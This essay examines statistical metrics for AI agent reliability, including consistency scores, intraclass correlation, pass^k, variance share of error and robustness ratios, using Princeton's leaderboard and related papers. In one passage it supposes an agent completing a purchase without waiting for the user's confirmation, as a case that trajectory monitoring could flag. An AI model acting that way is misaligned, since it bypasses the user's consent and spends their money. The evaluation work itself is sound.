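The revised score is a rescaled agreement rate. Two runs of a task end the same way with probability p² + (1 − p)², and doubling that and subtracting 1 gives the revised score, (2p − 1)². A's agreement rate of 52% becomes 0.04, and C's 82% becomes 0.64. Because accuracy sets a minimum for the agreement rate, it also sets one for the revised score.

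To find that minimum, take the average of 2p − 1 over all tasks, which is 2a − 1, where a is accuracy. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². The difference between the two depends on how much success rates vary from task to task:

outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4 × (variance of p between tasks)

For B, the variance between tasks is 0.24, so its score is 0.04 + 4 × 0.24 = 1. For A and C, this variance is zero, so both score at the floor.

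The floor on the consistency score is U-shaped. It is 0.36 at 20% accuracy, 0 at 50%, and 0.36 again at 80%. Suppose a developer improves an agent from a 20% success rate on every task to 50% on every task. Its consistency score falls from 0.36 to 0, and a further improvement to 80% on every task only brings it back to 0.36. At 99% accuracy, no agent can score below 0.96.

Only the second term of the equation distinguishes agents with the same accuracy. Dividing that term by the largest value it can take at that accuracy gives the intraclass correlation, a separate measure of consistency. The revised score instead adds the two terms together, so agents can get the same score for different reasons. For example, an agent with 60% accuracy scores 0.64 if it gets the same result every time it runs on each of five tasks out of eight and succeeds 60% of the time on each of the others. C also scores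 0.64, although its result is not certain on any task.

Scores for real agents show some of the same U-shape. Princeton lists 15 agents under the corrected metric. The five with the highest outcome consistency are the least accurate agent and four agents with accuracies between 74% and 80%. The table shows that least accurate agent, the lowest scorer and one of the highest scorers.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Floor at that accuracy |
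|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.36 |

All three agents are well above the floor, so differences between tasks also contribute substantially to their scores. Only one agent has accuracy below 27%, so there is very little data for the left side of the U. Still, an agent that fails five times out of six gets a higher consistency score than another in the same list with 71.1% accuracy. This matters for published claims that smaller models are often more consistent.

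Users experience the agreement rate directly, which is a good reason to report the score with the fixed denominator. Two customers who bring an agent the same request notice whether they get the same outcome, and they don't care whether accuracy is the cause. But this doesn't justify treating the score as separate from accuracy.

### Too few runs make agents look consistent

The calculations so far have used each agent's true success rates, but researchers have only the rates they observe, which tend to be too extreme when there are few runs. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on a task will sometimes succeed in five runs out of five and look perfectly consistent.

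The size of the error follows from the variance of the observed rate, which is p(1 − p)/K. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Because the formula doubles p̂, that variance counts four times, and the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For A with five runs, the second term is 4 × 0.24 / 5 = 0.19, so its expected score is 0.23 instead of 0.04. C's expected score rises from 0.64 to 0.71, while B's stays at 1 because its results never vary. With a single run per task, the two terms add up to 1 for every agent, so every agent looks perfectly consistent.

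The next table shows the lowest score that an agent can expect at a given accuracy.

| Accuracy | 3 runs per task | 5 runs per task | 20 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The Princeton paper defends the population variance by arguing that the metric should describe the observed runs, not estimate a hypothetical population. That is reasonable for recording test results, but the score is too optimistic for people who deploy an agent, because they care about its future runs.

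The bias doesn't change the order of agents' expected scores when all of them have the same number of runs. With five runs, every agent's expected distance from a perfect score is a fifth too small. Multiplying the distance by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, corrects this. For the lowest outcome score in Princeton's list, 0.55, multiplying by 1.25 increases the distance from 0.45 to about 0.56, so the corrected score is about 0.44.

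Keeping the sample variance and changing only the denominator to 0.25 would have avoided the bias. A task with two or three successes in five would then score −0.2, which looks strange, but the average over many tasks would be right. A's average would be 0.04. Clipping the negative values to zero would bring back part of the bias and raise A's expected score to about 0.16.

Even without the bias, the revised score still varies by chance. With 26 tasks and five runs each, its standard deviation across rounds of testing is about 0.055 for an agent like A, so a gap of a few hundredths between two such agents could easily be due to chance.

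## Which other consistency measures do better?

Besides outcome consistency, five other measures summarize repeated runs using only successes and failures, so each gives agents A, B and C a definite score. A and C are both as inconsistent as their accuracies allow, and B never varies, so a measure that separates consistency from accuracy should give A and C the same score and B a different one.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
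|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@8 | Average of 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| pass^8 | Average of p⁸ | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Intraclass correlation | Variance of p between tasks / a(1 − a) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa for two runs | (Observed − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance share of error | Average of p(1 − p) / (1 − a) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.90 |

In these formulas, p is the success rate on one task, a is accuracy, and the averages are over tasks.

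### At least one success, or all successes

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits an owner who can check the results and retry, while pass^k suits work in which every run matters, such as answering the same refund request from eight customers. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend "all-of-k reporting" as one remedy for benchmarks that publish only averages.

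At a fixed accuracy, pass^k does detect inconsistency. C scores 0.43 on pass^8, while an agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks scores 0.90. But pass^k also rises with accuracy. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task scores 0.66, higher than B's 0.60, even though its results vary as much as its accuracy permits and B's never vary. For an agent with accuracy a, pass^k lies between aᵏ, when the success rate is the same on every task, and a, when the agent always solves the same set of tasks and fails the rest.

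Rabanser and colleagues treat the gap between pass@k and pass^k as a sign of unreliability, and the gap is substantial according to Princeton's dashboard. It is zero for B at any k, which is a good property. At k = 8, however, it is 0.98 for A and 0.57 for C, so accuracy still affects it. At k = 2, it equals the chance that two runs of a task end differently, so it gives the same information as outcome consistency. As k grows, the gap approaches the share of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. That share is 1 for both A and C, but it would also be 1 for an agent that fails once in a thousand runs on every task.

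Pass^k is also hard to estimate from a small number of runs. Squaring the observed success rate overestimates pass^2 on average. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, squaring 0.8 gives 0.64, but the unbiased estimate is the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded, which is 6 out of 10. An unbiased estimate of pass^8 requires at least eight runs.

### Intraclass correlation

Since pass^2 must lie between a² and a, one way to remove the effect of accuracy is to ask how far along that range an agent falls:

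(average of p² − a²) / (a − a²)

The top of this fraction is the variance of p between tasks, and the bottom is a(1 − a), the total variance of all the successes and failures. The fraction is therefore the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from differences between runs of the same task. This share is called the intraclass correlation, or ICC, and psychologists and medical researchers have long used it to check whether repeated measurements agree.

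A and C each succeed at the same rate on every task, so both have an ICC of 0. All of B's variance lies between tasks, so its ICC is 1.

The link to outcome consistency follows from the equation in the previous section, which adds (2a − 1)² to four times the variance of p. The first term equals 1 − 4a(1 − a), and the variance of p is a(1 − a) × ICC. Substituting both gives

outcome consistency = 1 − 4a(1 − a)(1 − ICC)

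The factor 4a(1 − a) makes outcome consistency depend on accuracy. It is 0.96 at 60% accuracy, 0.36 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%, so even an agent with an ICC of 0 loses very little of its score once its accuracy is high. The two agents in the previous section both score 0.64 on outcome consistency, but the one with 60% accuracy has an ICC of 0.625 and C has an ICC of 0.

Given enough tasks, the ICC is variation independent of accuracy, meaning that any value of one can occur with any value of the other. For example, an agent has 90% accuracy and an ICC of 0.5 if it succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks, always on 45%, and never on 5%. Changing the success rate and the shares of tasks gives any other pair of values.

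*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applied the ICC to agents. The study ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on every question at each of GAIA's three difficulty levels. The last column below shows outcome consistency, calculated from the study's figures using the equation above.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Implied outcome consistency |
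|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.63 |

On the hardest questions, outcome consistency and the ICC rank the models in opposite orders. GPT-4o fails 93% of the time, so two of its runs usually end the same way and its outcome consistency is high. But its few successes are scattered across the questions, so success on a question in one run poorly predicts success in the next. The ICC reflects only this scatter, so GPT-4o's ICC is low.

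Mustahsan and colleagues also tested a wider set of models on 50 questions from GAIA and 50 from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining information from several documents. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 77.3%, and the lowest ICC, 0.50. GPT-4o with search had a lower accuracy, 63.5%, but a higher ICC, 0.74. The rank correlation between accuracy and ICC, calculated from the published scores, is −0.21 for the eight models tested on FRAMES and 0.64 for the seven tested on GAIA. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, but the opposite signs at least suggest that the ICC doesn't simply track accuracy.

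The researchers also say that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too, which seems wrong. If a developer turned A into C, accuracy would rise from 60% to 90% on every task and the ICC would stay at 0, but the improvement would be real and every user would notice it. A confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is the right way to check whether a gain is luck. The researchers' more modest suggestion, to use the ICC to choose between agents of similar accuracy, is easier to defend.

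The ICC's main weakness is that it depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose someone adds 100 harder tasks to C's benchmark, and C succeeds on them 10% of the time. C's behavior on the original tasks hasn't changed, but its success rates now vary between tasks, with a variance of 0.16 out of a total of 0.25, so its ICC rises from 0 to 0.64. Its outcome consistency stays at 0.64. A benchmark designer can therefore raise every agent's ICC by mixing very easy tasks with very hard ones, and ICCs from different benchmarks aren't comparable. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a value below 0.5 can mean either an inconsistent agent or tasks of similar difficulty.

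Testing all agents on the same tasks helps only partly. Tasks that range from easy to impossible for a weak agent may all be easy for a strong one, so its success rates can't differ as much from task to task.

Having few runs biases the ICC, as it does outcome consistency, because Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of the observed success rates as the variance between tasks. When an agent's true ICC is 0, their formula gives about 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of runs per task. That is 0.33 with two runs, 0.17 with five and 0.02 with 64. The bias appears in their results, where GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest GAIA questions fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Subtracting the average within-task variance, divided by K, from the variance of the observed rates removes most of the error.

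The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) settled after 8 to 16 runs on the two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest, all more than the five runs Princeton used.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa comes from studies in which two people sort the same items into categories. They would agree on some items even if they sorted at random, so kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its maximum possible value.

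For two runs of an agent with accuracy a, chance agreement is a² + (1 − a)², which is also the minimum agreement rate at that accuracy. A's and C's runs agree at this minimum rate, so their kappa is 0. B's runs always agree, and chance agreement at its accuracy is 52%, so its kappa is (1 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 1.

These values match the ICC's because the two measures reduce to the same formula. Two runs of a task with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two unrelated results with the same overall accuracy a disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). Kappa is 1 minus the average of the first probability across tasks divided by the second, which simplifies to the variance of p divided by a(1 − a). So when both runs come from the same agent, kappa is not an alternative to the ICC, and it depends just as much on the mix of tasks.

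Both measures are fragile near perfect accuracy. Suppose an agent attempts 26 tasks five times each and fails in two of the 130 runs. Kappa over all pairs of runs is 0.24 if both failures are on the same task, but −0.02 if they are on different tasks. Moving one failure is therefore enough to change the result from some consistency beyond chance to none.

Kappa is more useful for comparing two different models. This version, called error consistency, measures whether the models fail on the same questions more often than expected from their accuracies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) criticizes error consistency for counting two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, and for ignoring the probabilities that models assign to each answer. The paper proposes a replacement, CAPA, which uses those probabilities and subtracts the agreement expected from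 independent models with the same accuracies.

Repeated runs can also make different mistakes. An airline agent that books a different wrong flight in each of five attempts fails every time, so all the measures in the table above count it as consistent on that task. To tell these mistakes apart, CAPA would need a probability for each possible answer, which is available for multiple-choice questions but not for most agent tasks. With only success and failure to compare, CAPA reduces to ordinary error consistency.

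### The share of error that comes from variance

Another approach measures how much of an agent's error comes from variation in its behavior, rather than how much its behavior varies. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study whether future AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. It splits error into squared bias, where bias is the gap between a model's average behavior and the correct answer, and variance around that average. Its measure, "error-incoherence", is total variance divided by total error.

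For plain successes and failures, the calculation is short. Each failure has a squared error of 1, so the average error on a task is 1 − p. The average outcome falls short of success by 1 − p, which makes the squared bias (1 − p)². The remainder, p(1 − p), is variance. Averaging over tasks and dividing gives

variance share = a(1 − ICC)

This share is 0.6 for A, 0 for B and 0.9 for C. It can never exceed accuracy, and it equals accuracy for an agent with the same success rate on every task. Improving A to match C would cut failures from 40% to 10% but raise its "incoherence" by half. Dividing the share by accuracy would remove the problem, but the result is just 1 − ICC.

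Hägele and colleagues mostly worked with richer data, so this formula applies to only part of their study. On multiple-choice questions, they measured how answers spread over all the options, so varied wrong answers also count as variance. On SWE-bench, where agents repair software, they recorded which unit tests each repair passed and compared that with a repair that passes every test. The formula applies there, with the share of unit tests passed in place of accuracy.

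They took at least 30 samples per question from most models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, the variance share was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Accuracy usually falls on such questions, which by the simple formula would lower the share, so the formula doesn't explain the increase.

Longer reasoning could still just reflect harder questions. To check, the researchers split each question's answers at the median reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning had a clearly higher variance share, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

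The results for model size are less clear. The researchers sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models grew, the share of error that came from variance fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so a greater share of their remaining error came from variance.

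They also averaged o4-mini's answers on GPQA. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If variance and squared bias start out equal, averaging four answers cuts variance's share of the error from 50% to 20%. Agents that act in the world often can't average their attempts this way, because they can't undo one attempt before making the next.

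Critics objected to both the measure and the conclusions. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM described a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would count as extremely incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, even though it makes almost no errors. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that the evidence on model size tended to go against the paper's claim, since variance made up a smaller share of error in Google's larger Gemma 3 models on four of five groups of questions.

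Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, agreed about the broken model but replied that the measure was only meant to describe what errors look like when they happen, not how many there are. He called the effect of model size complex and the effect of task length "extremely robust".

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges even the comparison within questions. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the answer options than a short one. If so, answers would vary more with longer reasoning because of how the questions are built, regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the variance combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

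Sohl-Dickstein's reply is reasonable for a study of how AI systems fail. But the variance share is a flawed reliability metric because it rises when a developer removes repeatable errors, a change users would welcome.

### Action and cost measures

Two of the Princeton measures, trajectory and resource consistency, compare an agent's actions and resource use across runs, so their formulas don't include the success rate. In versions that use only successful runs, success determines which runs are compared but not how similar they are. We can't infer the actions of A, B or C from their success rates, so each could score high or low. In this sense, the measures are variation independent of accuracy by construction.

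One trajectory score uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the mix of actions in each pair of runs. Entropy measures how spread out a mix is, and the divergence is the entropy of the pair's average mix minus the average of the two mixes' entropies. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. If one run is half searches and half page reads and the other is all searches, the divergence is 0.81 − (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.31. The score is 1 minus the average divergence across all pairs, or 0.69 for this pair alone.

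The other trajectory score compares the order of actions by edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Rabanser and colleagues divide this distance by the length of the longer run. Suppose one run searches, reads, calculates and answers, and another reads, searches, calculates and answers. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions, and each run has four steps, so the order score is 0.5.

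Real agents also score substantially higher on the mix of actions than on their order, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when".

Resource consistency is based on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a quantity across runs divided by its mean. The researchers average this over quantities such as cost, time and number of calls, then raise *e* to the negative of that average. If the standard deviation of every quantity is half its mean, the score is 0.61.

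The scale penalizes erratic agents rather lightly. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent too erratic to budget for, which uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on another. If the score is calculated with the population standard deviation, this agent would get 0.40 on those two runs. The lowest possible score would be 0.37 with two runs and 0.14 with five.

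A consistency measure can correlate with accuracy across real agents even if its formula leaves out the success rate, and run length is a likely cause. Suppose two runs have a 5% chance of diverging at each step and share nothing afterwards. On average, runs of five steps would match on 86% of their steps, and runs of 40 steps on only 41%. An agent that gives up early would therefore look more consistent than one that keeps working until it finds the answer. Rabanser and colleagues report that Gemini and many Claude models take far more actions on hard GAIA tasks, and that costs become less predictable on complex tasks for most models.

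The effect can also go the other way. Two-step runs that share only one action have a divergence of 0.5, while small differences in the mix of actions tend to even out in long runs.

The table below shows the five highest-ranked agents on Princeton's consistency leaderboard for GAIA.

| Accuracy | Mix of actions | Order of actions | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 20.0% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
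| 28.1% | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 71.5% | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 22.0% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The three agents with the most repeatable actions all have accuracies of 35% or less, although another weak agent's actions are no more repeatable than the strong agent's. These three come from the top of a ranking, not a random sample, so they can't show whether accuracy and trajectory scores are related. Earlier evidence pointed the other way, since the most accurate of the four models in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* also used the fewest action sequences. Publishing the average number of steps beside each score would help readers judge how much of the difference comes from run length.

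A high score is also not always desirable. Repeatable actions do make an agent easier to audit, and a change in its usual routine can be a warning. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that comparing trajectories would flag an agent that completes a purchase without waiting for the user to confirm it. But they also note that an agent with several ways of solving a problem may cope better with an unexpected obstacle, and that larger models may score lower because they have more routes to a solution. For a brainstorming tool, producing the same ideas every time is a defect. A commenter on RobertM's post made a similar point about games such as poker, where the best strategy is often to randomize.

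Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users leave out trajectory consistency. By default, trajectory, outcome and resource consistency each make up a third of their combined consistency score. On the GAIA leaderboard, the agent with 34.7% accuracy has a combined score of 0.72, and the one with 71.5% accuracy has 0.67. Both score 0.70 for outcomes, and their resource scores differ by 0.01, so almost all of the weaker agent's lead comes from repeating its actions more closely.

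## Do ratios of perturbed to normal accuracy separate robustness from capability?

Consistency metrics compare runs under identical conditions. To measure robustness, researchers change, or perturb, the conditions and see how much of an agent's accuracy survives. Rabanser and colleagues do this with tool failures, changes of format and rewordings of the task, and they use one formula for all three:

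robustness = min(accuracy when perturbed / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent that does better than normal scores 1, because the formula cuts off, or clamps, any ratio above that.

Dividing perturbed accuracy by normal accuracy removes the effect of capability if the perturbation causes a fixed share q of otherwise successful runs to fail and never causes an otherwise failing run to succeed. Accuracy then drops from a to a(1 − q), so the ratio is 1 − q for strong and weak agents alike.

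The clamped ratio is also variation independent of accuracy, since perturbed accuracy can lie anywhere between zero and the normal level. Without the clamp, the maximum score would depend on accuracy, at 1.67 for an agent with 60% accuracy and 1.11 for one with 90%. But this reasoning applies to an agent's true accuracies, and researchers have only estimates of them.

### The three perturbations

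To test prompt robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task that imitate hurried typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer, the customer writes in the same style throughout the conversation.

The rewordings are supposed to preserve the meaning exactly. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording of it names France and Paris, so the agent can skip the first two steps of reasoning. The published protocol discards rewordings shorter than ten characters but doesn't check that the others are as hard as the original, so a prompt score partly depends on how well GPT-4o reworded the questions.

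To test environment robustness, the researchers changed the format of data and tools. On τ-bench, a field called flight_number becomes flightNumber, 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and the whole response is wrapped in an extra layer of structure. On GAIA, the program also edits the question by putting it in lower case, rewriting dates and adding "Please" and "Thank you", so this test overlaps with the rewording test. The researchers used the medium setting. A harsher one also abbreviates field names and adds irrelevant text.

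To test fault robustness, a fault injector between the agent and its tools triggers a fault on 20% of calls. Nine in ten faults are obvious errors (timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections). The rest are truncated, malformed or empty responses.

The next table shows the number of perfect scores. The GAIA row comes from the *Benchmark* page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the platform that hosts the reliability dashboard. The τ-bench row comes from HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which has earlier results.

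| Benchmark | Agents | Fault score of 1.00 | Environment score of 1.00 | Range of prompt scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 15 | 10 | 8 | 0.66–1.00 |
| τ-bench | 13 | 7 | 9 | 0.74–1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that fault and environment robustness have hit a ceiling, while prompt robustness still varies widely. They find it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures but do worse when a request is casually worded. There are exceptions, such as an agent on Princeton HAL's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page. In results from March 2026, it kept all of its accuracy when formats changed, but only 81% under faults and 74% under rewording.

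The researchers also found that robustness had no systematic relationship with GAIA's three difficulty levels, which they take as a sign that it is "largely orthogonal to task complexity". This is weak evidence, because a score stuck near 1 can't vary much with difficulty. The researchers make an exception for prompt robustness, the only one of the metrics not stuck near 1.

### How many faults reach the agent?

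The ceiling for faults may have little to do with the agent's skill. Rabanser and colleagues write that the agent may retry a failed call up to three times, but in their published pseudocode, the fault injector makes the retries. When it triggers a fault, it makes up to three recovery attempts, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If one succeeds, the injector runs the tool normally and returns the correct result, at most 0.3 seconds late.

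A fault reaches the agent only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%. The agent therefore receives faults on 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of calls.

At that rate, an agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter no faults in 81% of its runs. Suppose it is so brittle that, when a run contains any fault, it fails half the tasks it would otherwise have completed. It would still score 0.90. If every triggered fault reached it, 89% of its runs would contain at least one, and it would score 0.55.

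The program that produced the scores may not match the pseudocode. The lowest scores allow a rough check. One agent on GAIA has a fault score of 0.62. At the lower rate of 2.1%, even an agent that failed every time it saw a fault would need about 23 calls per task to lose 38% of its successes. GAIA runs can be that long, so the lower rate is possible, but the score makes me doubt it a little. Someone with access to the logs could settle this by counting the faults each agent received.

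The number of calls affects the score at any fault rate. If 2.1% of calls return a fault, and faults ruin half of the runs in which they occur, an agent scores 0.95 when it makes five calls per task and 0.71 when it makes 40. Two agents with the same ability to recover can therefore get very different scores if one makes more calls, and some capable models take many more actions on hard tasks.

A success rate also doesn't show how a run succeeded. *MAS-FIRE*, a study of faults in teams of agents, notes that success may come from robustness or from "a lucky retry". A run can also succeed because no fault occurred. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) puts its fault injector in the same position, between the agent and its tools, but measures recovery as well as task success. Another remedy would be to inject exactly one fault into every run, so that every agent faces the same number of faults.

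Obvious errors may also be easier to handle. An agent can see from a server error that something went wrong, whereas an empty or outdated result looks like an answer. On his blog about coding agents, Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a test called AgentCheck in which the best agent handled only 29 of 40 cases of bad data. In another post, Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports that on three benchmarks from mid-2026, ToolMaze, ToolBench-X and ToolFailBench, agents were much worse at recovering from tool failures than at completing tasks with working tools. Larger models did not close the gap. These summaries are second-hand, but they cast doubt on the idea that agents have mastered tool failures.

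### Points, ratios and odds

Even with perfect measurements, researchers have to choose a scale for the loss of accuracy. Suppose rewording the tasks lowers one agent's accuracy from 90% to 80% and another's from 50% to 40%.

| Scale | From 90% to 80% | From 50% to 40% | Which agent looks sturdier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Share of successes kept | 0.89 | 0.80 | The first |
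| Growth in failures | 2.0 times | 1.2 times | The second |
| Fall in the odds of success | 2.25 times | 1.5 times | The second |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They fall from 9 to 4 for the first agent and from 1 to 0.67 for the second, so using odds reverses the Princeton ratio's ranking.

The accuracy ratio suits perturbations that affect all agents equally often, such as an outage that ends one run in ten. Comparing odds suits perturbations that make every task somewhat harder. Desai and colleagues modeled the odds of success on benchmark questions as e^(θ − b), where θ is ability and b is difficulty. In this model, raising the difficulty by 0.69 halves the odds for every agent. If all the tasks are equally hard, an agent with 90% accuracy falls to 82% and one with 50% accuracy falls to 33%. Their accuracy ratios are 0.91 and 0.67, even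 though the tasks became harder by the same amount for both.

When success rates differ between tasks, the overall odds ratio depends on the mix of tasks, as the intraclass correlation does. For example, an agent might succeed 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, for an accuracy of 50%. Halving its odds on every task lowers these rates to 82% and 5%, and its accuracy to 43.5%. Its overall odds fall by a factor of only 1.3, compared with 2 for an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on every task. Another problem is that odds are infinite at 100% accuracy.

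The choice of scale matters most for accurate agents. In *ReliabilityBench*, perturbing the tasks lowered success from 96.9% to 88.1%. The ratio of 0.91 makes the drop look small, but failures nearly quadrupled, from 3.1% to 11.9%, and the odds of success fell by a factor of 4.2. An owner whose staff have to clean up after each failure will care most about the growth in failures. The benchmark reports success rates as a function of how many runs must all succeed, how strongly the tasks change and how often the infrastructure fails, so readers can choose their own scale.

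All four scales compare averages, so they miss changes in which tasks an agent gets right. If a rewording made Agent B fail on 15 of the 60 tasks it reliably solves and succeed on 15 it normally fails, its accuracy would stay at 60% and its ratio would be 1. An owner who relied on it for a fixed list of tasks would not call that robust.

### The precedent in image recognition

Image recognition researchers faced a similar choice. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich tested image classifiers on photographs with added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. They divided each classifier's error rate on the corrupted photographs by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and called the result corruption error. A classifier can improve this score just by being more accurate on ordinary photographs, so they added relative corruption error, which divides the increase in a classifier's error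 rate from ordinary to corrupted photographs by the increase in AlexNet's.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AlexNet's error rate rises from 40% to 70% on corrupted images and a newer network's rises from 25% to 55%. Both rise by 30 points, so the newer network's relative corruption error is 30/30 = 1, which means no progress. Its corruption error of 55/70 = 0.79 looks like progress only because its error rate started lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet networks.

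The relative measure works in percentage points, so it favors classifiers that have little accuracy to lose. A classifier that guesses at random gets a perfect score of 0 because fog can't make its guesses any worse. Dividing by normal accuracy, as the Princeton ratio does, avoids rewarding a useless agent in this way, but an agent with no successes then has no score.

### Clamping penalizes less accurate agents

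Even if a perturbation has no effect, an agent's measured accuracy varies by chance, so some ratios of perturbed to normal accuracy will be above 1 and others below. Clamping the ratios at 1 lowers only the high ones, which makes the average fall below 1.

The next table shows the average score of agents that the perturbation doesn't affect, with 26 tasks and one run per task in each condition.

| Agent | Accuracy | Average clamped ratio |
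|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 20% of the time on every task | 20% | 0.83 |
| A | 60% | 0.92 |
| B | 60% | 1.00 |
| C | 90% | 0.97 |

All four agents should score 1. Clamping lowers the scores of less accurate agents more because the same amount of random variation is larger relative to their normal accuracy. It also penalizes inconsistency, which is why A scores lower than B at the same accuracy. The metric therefore partly duplicates outcome consistency.

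If T is the number of tasks, a is accuracy and ICC is the intraclass correlation, an unaffected agent falls short of 1 by roughly

0.56 × √((1 − a)(1 − ICC) / (aT))

The square root comes from the standard deviation of the gap between two measured accuracies, divided by a. The formula slightly overstates the shortfall when there are few tasks, giving 0.09 for A instead of 0.08. More data reduces the shortfall slowly. A would average about 0.97 on GAIA's 165 tasks, and about 0.96 on the 26 tasks with five runs per task in each condition.

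Real agents are more consistent than A, so their penalty is smaller, but individual scores still depend on very few runs. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5* page lists an accuracy of 79.5% on τ-bench and an environment score of 0.919, which fits 19 successes in a single perturbed run of the 26 tasks. Two more successes would have raised the score to 1. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2* page lists an accuracy of 60.3% and a score of 0.894, which fits 14 successes, fewer than two below what its normal accuracy would give. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% and a score of 0.938, which fits five successes. One more success would have raised the score to 1, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.75.

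Claude 3 Haiku's robustness, averaged over all three perturbations, is 0.98, and GPT-5.5's is 0.97. A metric separate from accuracy should allow a weak agent to match a strong one, so the near-tie is not a flaw in itself. But Claude 3 Haiku has only about five successes that the perturbations could turn into failures, so its score is weak evidence that it is robust.

Scores at the ceiling of 1 may also reflect chance rather than robustness. If a perturbation has no effect, an agent's perturbed accuracy will equal or exceed its normal accuracy a little over half the time, and the agent will then score exactly 1. Across the two leaderboards in the earlier table, 34 of the 56 fault and environment scores are 1.00. Apart from a few very low scores, this is about what we would expect if these perturbations did nothing to most agents, so they may be too mild to test robustness.

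### Noise in a shared denominator

In 1897, Karl Pearson showed that dividing two unrelated measurements by the same third one makes them look related. If someone assembled skeletons from a shuffled pile of bones, the lengths of two bones would be unrelated, but their ratios to a third would be correlated. The correlation would be about 0.5 if all three lengths varied by the same percentage.

The Princeton ratios have this structure, since normal accuracy is the denominator of all three. Suppose every agent in a group has a true accuracy of 60% with or without perturbations, and every accuracy is measured with the same amount of noise. An agent that happened to do well in its normal runs would get low ratios for faults, formats and rewordings. Before clamping, each pair of ratios would correlate at about 0.5 across the group, which could look like evidence of a general robustness trait. Each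 ratio would also correlate at about −0.7 with measured normal accuracy.

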